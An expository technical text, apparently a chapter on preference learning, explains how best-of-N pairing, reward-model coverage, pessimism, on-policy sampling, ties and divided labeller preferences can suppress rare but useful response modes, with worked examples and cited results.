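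The researchers also followed a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family through its training. With single requests, the diversity of its poems fell from 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30, compared with 45.4 for the base model. Evidently, much of the variety remained after preference training and could be elicited with a different prompt. Smaller models benefited less from verbalized sampling and sometimes wrote worse responses with it.

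Verbalized sampling can therefore supply the candidate responses for a preference dataset. It doesn't change labellers' preference for familiar responses, and if the prompt asks for improbable ones, labellers may be inclined to reject them. The probabilities should be hidden from labellers, who could take them as a hint about which answer is normal.

### Best-of-N pairs

Many developers generate *N* responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response, which is either the worst of the *N* or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of the generator's responses that are no better than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the share that are strictly worse. The best of *N* is *y* with probability

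$$P_{\text{best}}(y)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the *N* responses beats *y*. The second removes the cases in which all of them are worse. The theory is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the generator. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry reward is then

$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

where *P*_base is the generator's own distribution. This reward always puts the responses in the judge's order, but the gaps between them depend on *N*. Suppose the generator produces A, B and C in the writers' proportions, and a judge who likes full answers always prefers A to B and B to C.

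| | *N* = 2 | *N* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best response is C | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Share of pairs that compare B with C | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| A's learned lead over B | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| A's learned lead over C | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |

The judge's opinion is the same in both columns, but A's lead over C nearly triples because C can win only when every candidate is C, which becomes extremely rare. A small but consistent dislike of brevity would produce these same leads, so the reward model can't distinguish that dislike from a serious objection to C. Comparisons between B and C also almost disappear.

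Pairing the best response with the worst puts C in the data more often. With *N* at 4, about 18 per cent of sets contain both A and C, and each yields a pair that C loses. A rare mode that the judge ranks last therefore appears in many pairs and loses them all, while a rare mode ranked in the middle tends to drop out of the data.

Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Larger *N* widens the gaps, so a reward model can learn the order from fewer labels, but it narrows the range of responses that the data compare. In their simulation, *N* = 2 matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than *N* = 8. On responses to UltraFeedback prompts, larger *N* again helped when labels were scarce, and smaller *N* caught up as the data grew but never did better. Both tests measured accuracy as agreement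 with a reference reward, so neither shows whether a valid but unpopular mode would receive a fair score.

They also recommend adjusting the mix of responses the generator produces to suit the distinctions that matter. The gap between two responses grows with the share of generated responses whose quality lies between them. For safety, that means keeping mediocre answers that fall between harmful and acceptable ones. On a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, raising the share of low-scoring candidates improved accuracy, while raising the share of high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This approach should help a reward model rank D below the other answers, but it doesn't particularly help C.

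Repeated selection can remove a rare mode. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simulations that retrain a simple model on samples chosen by a verifier. When each round's samples replaced the previous data, the smallest component of the mixture vanished with 100 or 300 samples per round and fell almost to zero with 500. One round of best-of-N labelling has a much milder effect, but a developer who trains on the winners and then samples new candidates from the trained model is running a similar loop.

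### Spending labels where the answer is uncertain

Active selection means choosing which response pairs from a pool to give people to label. Classical methods choose the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain. One standard criterion, G-optimal design, minimises the largest uncertainty in any pair's predicted score difference. D-optimal design minimises the overall uncertainty in the model's parameters.

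Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria waste labels when the goal is only to predict which response wins. Suppose the estimated difference for one pair lies between 1 and 5 points, and for another between −0.3 and 0.7. The first is more uncertain, but its winner is already clear. Their method prefers the second. In its ideal form, it divides the labels among pairs so as to minimise

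$$\max_{z}\;\frac{\text{uncertainty about the score difference in pair }z}{|\text{true score difference in pair }z|}$$

The true differences are unknown, so the working algorithm uses estimates and updates them as labels arrive. On real and synthetic preference data, it needed fewer labels than existing methods to reach the same accuracy.

Active selection helps a rare mode if the pool already contains it. The reward model has been trained on few examples of C, so its range of estimates for the difference between A and C will be wide and may well include zero, which gives the pair higher priority. But active selection can't request a response that nobody generated, and in Zhao and Jun's setting each prompt comes with just two responses.

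The theory also doesn't cover equally good modes, because it assumes that one mode in every pair is better. If A and C are equally good, no number of labels will show which is better, and the algorithm can keep using its label budget on them. The developer would rather stop once they know the difference is small.

Training a policy also depends on how much better the winning response is. If the interval for the difference in score runs from 0.02 to 0.5 points, it's clear which response is better, but with β at 0.1 the penalised objective could divide the loser's odds by anything from 1.2 to 148. The older aim of narrowing the interval is therefore better for preserving acceptable modes, at least for pairs whose scores are close.

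When a mode matters mainly to a minority, choosing the responses to compare also involves choosing the labellers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides one feedback budget among groups of people as well as among comparisons, using explicit priorities for whom the data should serve. Labels from people who have had to act in an emergency may be more informative about C than the same number of labels from a general pool.

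### Letting people write the alternatives

People can describe a mode that the model didn't produce and the developer didn't anticipate. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of the five countries. They used Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on one another's. The participants judged prepared responses to ten prompts and could describe a different response if none suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote the response they wanted. The researchers sorted these answers by the values expressed in them and used the results to choose the dimensions for the main survey.

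Inviting people to write an alternative only when every candidate has failed is efficient, because their effort goes to sets with gaps. A rare mode may still not turn up, since even 20 people writing independently can easily all miss one as rare as C. People who accept the best of four lists may also never consider what else was possible.

As with demonstrations, if people write every example of C and a model writes every example of A, the reward model may learn to score authorship. To prevent this, a model could rewrite all the candidates in a common style, as long as someone checks that it hasn't turned the short rule into another list.

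*PLURAL* (2026) uses a related approach on a large scale. It starts from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. A language model turns these into prompts with preferred and rejected responses, then expands them into more conversational text, producing about 500,000 comparisons. The researchers checked by hand for fidelity to the survey and for stereotypes. Using real people's views is an advantage over having a model make up diverse ones. But the comparisons are synthetic, and someone who gave a survey answer might not have preferred the response that the model built from it. The survey's fixed questions also limit which differences can appear, so somebody would probably have to write the responses for a mode like C, which depends on how an answer helps in the moment.

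## Fitting the reward model when a mode is missing from the comparisons

Some modes never reach the labellers, however carefully a developer chooses candidates, but the reward model still has to score them when the policy produces them. The Bradley-Terry loss covers only the responses that labellers compared, so a missing mode's score depends on the training setup and on what the mode has in common with other responses.

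### Scores that the comparisons don't determine

Suppose labellers compare A, the list of hazards, with D, the false reassurance, 100 times and prefer A 90 times. If A, B and D each have a separate score, the total loss is

$$-90\log\sigma(r_A-r_D)-10\log\sigma(r_D-r_A)$$

It is smallest when the predicted chance that A wins is 0.9, which gives

$$r_A-r_D=\ln\frac{90}{10}\approx 2.20$$

B's score doesn't appear in the loss, so a score of 50 for B fits the data exactly as well as a score of −50.

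The fitting algorithm still returns a score for B. Gradient descent leaves that score at its starting value because changing it has no effect on the loss. With a slight penalty on large scores, A ends near 1.10, D near −1.10 and B at 0. B would get the same score if it were the best answer or the worst, so the 0 is not evidence that B is of middling quality. Maximum-entropy IRL, by contrast, lowers the score of a mode that is missing from the demonstrations.

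Adding comparisons that include B may not determine how B scores relative to A. Suppose labellers also compare B with E, a reply about laundry that ignores the question, and prefer B 80 times out of 100. B then scores ln 4, or 1.39 points, above E. The dataset now contains both good modes, but adding ten points to both B and E would leave the loss unchanged, so A could be far above or far below B. B's smaller margin isn't evidence that B is worse than A, because E may be a less bad answer than D.

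In a comparison graph, each response is a dot, and a line joins any two responses that labellers compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparisons can determine all the scores, up to a shared constant, if the graph is connected. Here the graph consists of two separate pairs, A–D and B–E. Comparing a response from one pair with a response from the other would connect it.

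Even a connected graph doesn't guarantee finite scores. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beat one in the other group. If A wins all 100 comparisons with D, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises. If B also beats D every time, D connects A and B in the graph, but the comparisons still don't determine the difference between their scores, because D never wins against either.

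### Direct and indirect links

Now suppose that labellers compare B with D instead of E, and B also wins 90 times out of 100. A and B both score 2.20 above D, so the model rates them equal. This estimate is much less precise than a direct one. With *n* comparisons of two responses, one of which wins a share *p*, the standard error of the score difference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

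The standard error is 0.33 for each of the two links through D, and 0.47 for the difference between A and B, because the variances add. A hundred direct comparisons of A with B, evenly split, would give a standard error of 0.20. Matching that through D would take about 1,100 comparisons, because one-sided comparisons provide little information.

In the next stage of training, with β at 0.1, an error of 0.47 points changes the odds between A and B by a factor of about 110, while an error of 0.20 changes them by a factor of seven.

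An indirect estimate also depends more on the Bradley-Terry model being right. That model places all responses on one scale, and Fang and colleagues point out that no such scale can represent circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. A direct comparison of A with B needs no assumption about how labellers judge each of them against D.

*Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) uses a single number, the algebraic connectivity, to measure how firmly a set of comparisons holds together. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix,

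$$L=\sum_{\{i,j\}} n_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^{\top}$$

where *n*_ij is the number of comparisons between responses *i* and *j*, and *e*_i is a list of zeros with a one in position *i*. The number is zero when the graph is in separate pieces. With 100 comparisons each of A with D and B with D, it is 100. If labellers compare B with D only once, it drops to 1.5, although the total number of comparisons has only halved. The calculation doesn't use the verdicts, so a developer can do it before paying for any labels.

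Most preference datasets would fail this test badly. If each prompt has two responses, the graph has one line per prompt and no lines between prompts. Reward models work only because what they learn from some responses and prompts carries over to others.

### How shared features fill the gap

The simplest reward model that generalizes across responses scores each one as a weighted sum of a few features, with the weights learned from the comparisons. Suppose the features are whether an answer names a hazard and whether it falsely reassures the user. A has only the first feature, D has only the second, and B, which asks what the user has at home, has neither.

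The 100 comparisons of A with D then determine only that the first weight exceeds the second by 2.20. Each row of this table fits those comparisons equally well.

| Weight on naming a hazard | Weight on false reassurance | B's score relative to A | B's score relative to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| 0 | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 |

The model in the first row has learned to reward warnings, so it gives B the same score as a dangerous answer. The model in the last row has learned to penalise false reassurance, so it scores B as highly as A. A penalty on large weights selects the middle row.

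Comparisons on other prompts can show which row is right. Suppose that, for a question about medicines, labellers prefer a clarifying question to a false reassurance nine times out of ten. The weight on false reassurance must then be −2.20, as in the last row, and B gets a fair score although nobody has judged it on the cleaning question. This works if clarifying questions are about as useful in both cases. The scores would be wrong if clarifying questions suited medicines but wasted time when somebody was already breathing fumes.

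Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the data held 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but both reinforcement learning and DPO raised its probability while lowering the average probability of the responses that had won comparisons. The second simulation had 500 responses with no features in common, and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their rewards.

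Real reward models also learn different rewards where comparisons are missing. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that perform about equally well on data like their training data. The models disagree much more about which response is better when the responses come from policies trained to score highly on a reward model. Agreement is lowest between models that started from different pretraining runs. The comparisons were evidently consistent with several reward functions, and which one each model learned depended on choices unrelated to human preference.

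### Measuring how well the data cover a score difference

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn the idea of covered features into an error bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum θ\*·φ(*y*) of *d* known features. If *x*_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison *i*, the data covariance matrix is

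$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^{\top}$$

It records the directions in which compared responses differed. When every response has its own score, Σ is the graph Laplacian divided by *n*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; f,\qquad f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

Here *C* is a constant, *B* limits the size of the weights, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. γ is smaller when scores can lie far apart, because one-sided comparisons are less informative. The expression on the left, defined by ‖*v*‖²_M = *v*ᵀ*Mv*, counts errors most heavily in directions that the data cover well, so it can be small even when the weights are badly wrong in an uncovered direction.

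For a developer, the useful quantity is the error in a particular score difference. If two responses' features differ by *v*, that error is at most

$$f\cdot\|v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

The second factor measures how poorly the data cover the pair. In the cleaning example, with λ at 0.01, it is 1.0 for A and D but 7.1 for A and B. Collecting more comparisons of A with D doesn't fix this. If the developer shrinks λ in proportion to 1/*n*, *f* falls as 1/√*n*, but the factor for A and B grows as √*n*, so the bound on their difference never improves.

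### A bad policy from unlimited data

A reward model can fit its comparisons well and still be a poor target for training. Liu and colleagues describe this problem as making decisions with a misspecified model. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the problem persists however large the dataset grows. Their case has four responses with two relevant features. Labellers compare response 1 with response 2 *n* − 1 times, and response 2 with response 3 once.

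| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | *n* − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | *n* |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

The weight on the first feature depends entirely on the single comparison between responses 2 and 3, so adding more comparisons of 1 with 2 would not make it more accurate. Response 2 is one point worse than response 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still has a 27 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response chooses 1 or 2. It then loses at least one point compared with choosing response 4.

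The authors' remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of responses about which the data say little. For a single prompt, their method scores each response by the lowest value consistent with the error bound:

$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(y)=\hat\theta^{\top}(\phi(y)-v)-f\,\|\phi(y)-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

Here *v* is a reference point, and the suggested choice is the most common feature values in the data. With response 3 as the reference, the penalties on responses 1 and 2 stay about the same size as *n* grows, because nearly all the new data concern the other feature. The penalty on response 4 shrinks as 1/√*n*. No labeller saw response 4, but its one active feature is what distinguishes response 1 from response 2, so the data cover it well.

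Pessimism can therefore protect a good response that is missing from the data, provided that other comparisons cover its features. Zhu and colleagues prove that their policy's shortfall is at most proportional to *f* times a coverage coefficient, which is the same uncertainty factor calculated for the best policy. The data need to cover only the best policy, relative to the reference point. The proof assumes that the features are known and the reward is linear in them. For nonlinear reward functions, their error bound contains a term that doesn't disappear with more data.

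### Pessimism also marks down good answers

B has no such protection in the cleaning example, because the comparisons of A with D don't cover one direction of B's features. With A as the reference point and *f* set to 0.3, D scores −2.20 before the penalty and −2.50 after it. B scores −1.10 before the penalty, using the middle row of the weight table, and −3.23 after its penalty of 2.13. The penalty therefore puts B, an acceptable answer that nobody judged, below D, a dangerous answer that labellers rejected 90 times.

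Pessimism is meant to do this. If an unseen response could be as bad as D, it is sensible to avoid it while A is available. But a reward model can't penalise unseen bad modes and spare unseen good ones without other evidence that separates them. Avoiding unseen responses does little harm when any good answer will do, but more when a user needs the missing mode, as somebody already coughing needs C.

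Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give one formula that covers several ways of being pessimistic. Their reward model returns a distribution of possible scores for each response, which a developer can approximate by training several models. The pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the average of the scores and a very small one gives the lowest. Suppose half the models place B level with A, at 0, and half place it level with D, at −2.20. The average is −1.10. The formula gives −1.16 with β at 10, −1.61 with β at 1 and −2.13 with β at 0.1, so at a common setting B scores almost as low as D.

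One popular shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this is equivalent to truncating the formula when the multiple is 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the shortcut would give B a score of −7.15, far below the lowest score any model gave it. A developer who uses the shortcut with a weak KL penalty should check for scores below those of every model, because they come from the approximation.

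These methods also work only if the models disagree. If every model in the group has learned to reward warnings, all of them will score B low, and the small spread will make the low score look certain.

### Recent pessimistic reward models

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the reward model pessimistic with an extra round of training called PET. At each step, the algorithm draws 64 responses to a prompt and finds the one the current reward model scores highest. It then lowers that response's score relative to a reference policy's response, while a second loss term keeps the reward model in agreement with the human comparisons.

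When no comparison includes B, lowering its score does not worsen the second term. But training pushes B's score down only while B is the highest-scoring of the 64 responses. If each mode had its own score, B's would end just below that of the response that replaced it at the top. This seems milder than a fixed penalty for unfamiliarity, though a real network shares weights across responses, so training could also lower the scores of responses that resemble B.

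The researchers tested PET on summarizing online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. They used a language model to judge each policy's summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward used to train the policy | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward produced a useless policy, while training on the pessimistic reward produced the best policy in the table. That policy beat the one trained on the ordinary reward with a penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, so PET was more a replacement for the penalty than an improvement on it. The policy trained with PET alone also moved much further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 114 compared with 9.2. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that a KL penalty is too pessimistic and excludes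 some good policies. But their guarantee compares the result only with policies that the data cover, and win rates don't show whether a policy answers in one mode or several.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism when choosing the best of *N* responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. For one arithmetic problem, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer highest among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

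The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the method chose among 512 responses. The researchers trained the small network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

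Ignoring the reward model gave the best results on the two less familiar tests. Yu and colleagues explain that the penalty favours answers in a familiar format, which helps when the task has one correct answer and an expected layout. The penalty could work poorly for safety advice, where C's main advantage is its unusual brevity. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work on safety tasks too, but did not test it on any.

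They criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original model, because these can block better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty has a related problem, because the small network learns what is typical from the language model's output, regardless of which responses labellers compared. If the model answers in mode B 9 per cent of the time and in mode C 1 per cent, B will probably count as more familiar than C, although labellers have judged neither. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise penalises feature directions that a fine-tuned model's responses cover poorly. A developer who wants to know whether human judgements support a score should measure familiarity against the responses that labellers compared.

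Zhu and colleagues point out that the same uncertainty can guide active selection. In the cleaning example, the next pair to label would be A and B, where pessimism has the largest effect. Pessimism is then a precaution until labellers have judged B.

### Why direct preference optimisation needs wider coverage

DPO has no separate reward model to make pessimistic, because it treats β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) as the score of a response. Song and colleagues prove that some methods, including DPO, need data covering every possible policy, which they call global coverage. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, it is enough to cover policies close to the reference model, which is called local coverage.

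Suppose the reference model produces each of two responses half the time and never produces a third, and labellers like the first two equally. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the first two responses' scores. A policy that gives those responses 5 per cent each therefore has the same loss as the reference model, although it produces the third response 90 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if DPO gets the individual scores nearly right. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 points in both scores can move 9.5 per cent of the probability to the third response.

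Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the current policy. The KL penalty counts against the third response as soon as it appears. If the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the final policy's KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. That limit can be loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, it is 20. Even a divergence of 1 allows a response that the policy gives 10 per cent of the time to be more than 20,000 times as likely as before.

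Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, fits the fixed comparisons as DPO does, but also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. GPT-4 preferred a 2.8-billion-parameter model's summaries of online posts to the reference summaries 50.5 per cent of the time when the model was trained with HyPO, and 44.4 per cent with DPO. The KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4 per cent with HyPO and 42.2 per cent with DPO. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning.

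Humans don't judge HyPO's extra samples, so the samples keep the policy from drifting into unseen modes but give no evidence of whether those modes are good. If the reference model seldom answers in mode C, the penalty helps keep C rare.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

On-policy preference learning collects new judgements during training. In each round, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, labellers or a judging model compare them, and the algorithm updates the policy. Offline learning uses only comparisons collected at the start.

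Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why the first approach can need far fewer comparisons. Their coverage coefficient, *C*, compares how much the features vary under the ideal policy with how much they vary under the sampling policy, and equals the largest such ratio in any direction. Training on a first batch of comparisons moves the sampling policy closer to the ideal one. Its next responses then vary in more useful ways, so *C* falls and the next batch is more informative.

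To bring the error in the policy's weights down to ε, offline learning needs at least on the order of *C*/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy learning needs about

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *C* is the worst starting coverage and *R* limits the size of the weights. With *C* at 1,000, *R* at 4 and ε at 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,700 on-policy, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The theorem assumes a linear model that can represent the ideal policy and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues also found in experiments that on-policy methods did better than off-policy ones and improved steadily from round to round.

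However, the first batch must contain about *C* comparisons before the improvement can begin. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs based on a starting policy that almost never produces the better of two responses. Neither online nor offline learning can discover that response until it appears in a sample.

Later rounds of comparisons correct scores that are too high more readily than scores that are too low. The policy produces an overrated mode more often, so labellers reject it and the next round corrects its score, but it produces an underrated mode less often, which gives labellers fewer chances to correct the error. Suppose the policy answers in modes A, B and C 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the time, and the first reward model wrongly scores C one point below the others. With β at 0.1, C's share falls to about one response in 2 million, and the chance that C appears even once in the next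 10,000 pairs is less than 1 per cent. Pessimism makes underrating more likely, because it deliberately lowers the scores of modes with little data.

This example is consistent with the theory, because a policy that produces C so rarely has a very large coverage coefficient, and the theorem requires a batch far larger than 10,000.

Repeated rounds can also magnify small differences. Kim and colleagues criticise REBEL, a method that penalises each new policy for moving away from the previous round's policy. After *K* rounds with a fixed reward, the policy is proportional to

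$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_0 is the starting policy. If C scores 0.1 points below A and β is 0.1, one round divides C's odds relative to A by 2.7, and five rounds divide them by 148. Measuring the penalty from the original reference model in every round avoids this build-up.

Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of the comparisons from the current policy and half from a version of G-optimal design calculated before training. With this mix, two rounds are enough in theory, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But calculating the design requires a known list of possible responses, so for open-ended advice someone has to supply the missing modes, either by writing them or through negatively correlated sampling.

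Reserving a small share of the comparisons for C would help a lot. If a developer sets aside 500 of 10,000 comparisons for A against C, and labellers like the two equally, the standard error of the score difference between A and C is about 0.09 points. The developer would have to sample about 600 million pairs to get 500 such comparisons from the policy that had almost stopped producing C.

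## When several modes are present but share one score

Even if labellers compare every behaviour mode, the reward model can still score some of them wrongly, because it must combine all the judgements of a response into one number. If labellers find two modes equally good, any difference between their scores is an error. If some people prefer one mode and some the other, as in the five-country survey, no pair of scores is right for everyone.

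### Ties and coin flips

If A and B are equally good answers to the cleaning question and ten labellers who must pick one choose at random, one mode wins at least seven times in 352 of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices, or 34 per cent. A reward model that fits a separate score to each mode would then put the two at least ln(7/3), or 0.85 points, apart. The chance of so large a gap falls to 12 per cent with 20 comparisons and 0.7 per cent with 50, though smaller gaps remain common and later training magnifies them.

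Few datasets contain even ten judgements of the same pair, so reward models rely on features that many prompts share. Random errors on different prompts tend to cancel out, but biases that annotators share, such as typicality bias, do not.

The obvious remedy is to let labellers declare a tie. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds a threshold α that a response's lead has to overcome:

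$$P(y_1\text{ wins})=\sigma(r_1-r_2-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2\text{ wins})=\sigma(r_2-r_1-\alpha)$$

A preference model that allows ties assigns some probability to A winning, some to B winning and the rest to a tie. Suppose five of ten labellers call A and B equal, three prefer A and two prefer B. If we discard the ties, A's score is ln(3/2), or 0.41 points, higher than B's. Fitting all ten answers with the tie model reduces the lead to 0.27 points. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) build ties into DPO in *TODO*. They point out that ordinary DPO either learns a false preference from a tied pair or discards the pair.

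A tie label shows only that two responses deserve similar scores. Two dangerous responses can tie just as two good ones can, so it seems sensible to offer "both good" and "both bad" as separate options.

### Three explanations for an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single, anonymous, forced choices cannot distinguish between some explanations for an even split between A and B.

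| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People say "tie" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes from one occasion to the next | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds A and B equal and guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement, and offering a tie option reveals ties that a forced choice hides. A developer needs both to tell all three cases apart. Recruiting more people for the same forced choice only makes the estimate of 50 per cent more precise.

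The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from the effect of their lasting preferences. Somebody who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes a guess look like a lasting preference, so the second question should come much later.

It can also require a lot of data. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues tried to decide whether each question called for averaging out noise, personalising the answer or asking for more information. Their simulated cases lay at least 0.13 from the decision thresholds. At that margin, their formula guarantees the right decision on one question 95 per cent of the time with about 36,000 single choices, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with a tie option. The guarantee is very conservative, and the simulation used only 512 single choices and at most 64 of each other kind. Even that is far too many to collect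 for every prompt, but a developer could do it for a few important ones.

### A majority of 60 per cent

Suppose people really do disagree about the cleaning question. Sixty per cent rank the list of hazards (A) first, the short rule (C) second and the clarifying question (B) last. The other 40 per cent have the reverse order, perhaps because they don't want to read about products they don't own.

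The majority's choice wins 60 per cent of the comparisons in every pair. If the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted scores are evenly spaced, with C at 0, A at *s* and B at −*s*. The best fit makes A's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sigma(s)+\sigma(2s)=0.6+0.6$$

This gives *s* ≈ 0.27, so the order is A, C, B. A policy that maximises the score always answers in mode A, the minority's last choice. A KL penalty softens this only a little. If all three modes are equally common at the start and β is 0.1, 93 per cent of the answers are still in mode A.

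Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when labellers differ in ways that aren't captured in the reward model's input, and the data cover all pairs evenly, a single Bradley-Terry score ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Here the count is 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, excluding comparisons of a response with itself.

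Whether A is a bad choice depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another, which the comparisons don't record. If everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, A is worth 0.6 on average and B 0.4. C is everyone's second choice, so it is the best response if a second choice is worth 0.9 and the worst if it is worth 0.1. The comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such data. The Bradley-Terry score does recover it when the differences between people add the same kind of random variation to the value of every response.

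A response's average value and its success in pairwise votes differ most when a minority objects strongly. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90 per cent of people value one response at 1 and another at 0.5, while the other 10 per cent find the first response offensive and value it at −10. The first response has an average value of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative, yet it wins about 56 per cent of comparisons.

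The same paper shows that adding a third response can reverse the order of the first two, even if nobody likes the third best. For example, if one group values two responses at 6 and 1, and an equally large group values them at 3 and 9, the second response ranks slightly ahead. It falls behind when the data also include a third response that everyone values at 2, because the first group prefers this response to the second and the second loses those comparisons. The choice of which responses to compare can therefore change the ranking of modes already in the data.

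### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces the single score for each response with a distribution of scores. One version learns the distribution's mean and variance. Another learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. In both, the predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with equal draws counting as half a win.

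Three levels are enough to fit the 60/40 case exactly. C always gets the middle level, A gets the top level 60 per cent of the time and the bottom level otherwise, and B gets the top level 40 per cent of the time and the bottom level otherwise. If a developer then ranks responses by a low percentile instead of the average, C comes first, because nobody ranks it last.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons favour the more helpful response and half favour the more harmless one. The reward model had no labels to distinguish the two kinds. The researchers then gave it pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

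| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking rule reduced the failures, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. Learning a distribution didn't reduce the failures by itself, and the models that ranked by average did worse than the ordinary model.

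The distributions are also useful for diagnosis. With the mean-and-variance version, the response explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. A drop like that is a reason to look for a hidden difference between labellers or their instructions.

The method draws the scores for two responses independently, so it doesn't record that the people who dislike A are the ones who like B. It can find a compromise for a group but can't give each person the answer they want. Scoring responses by a low percentile also lowers the score of any response that a small group strongly dislikes, which could remove a mode that other users need.

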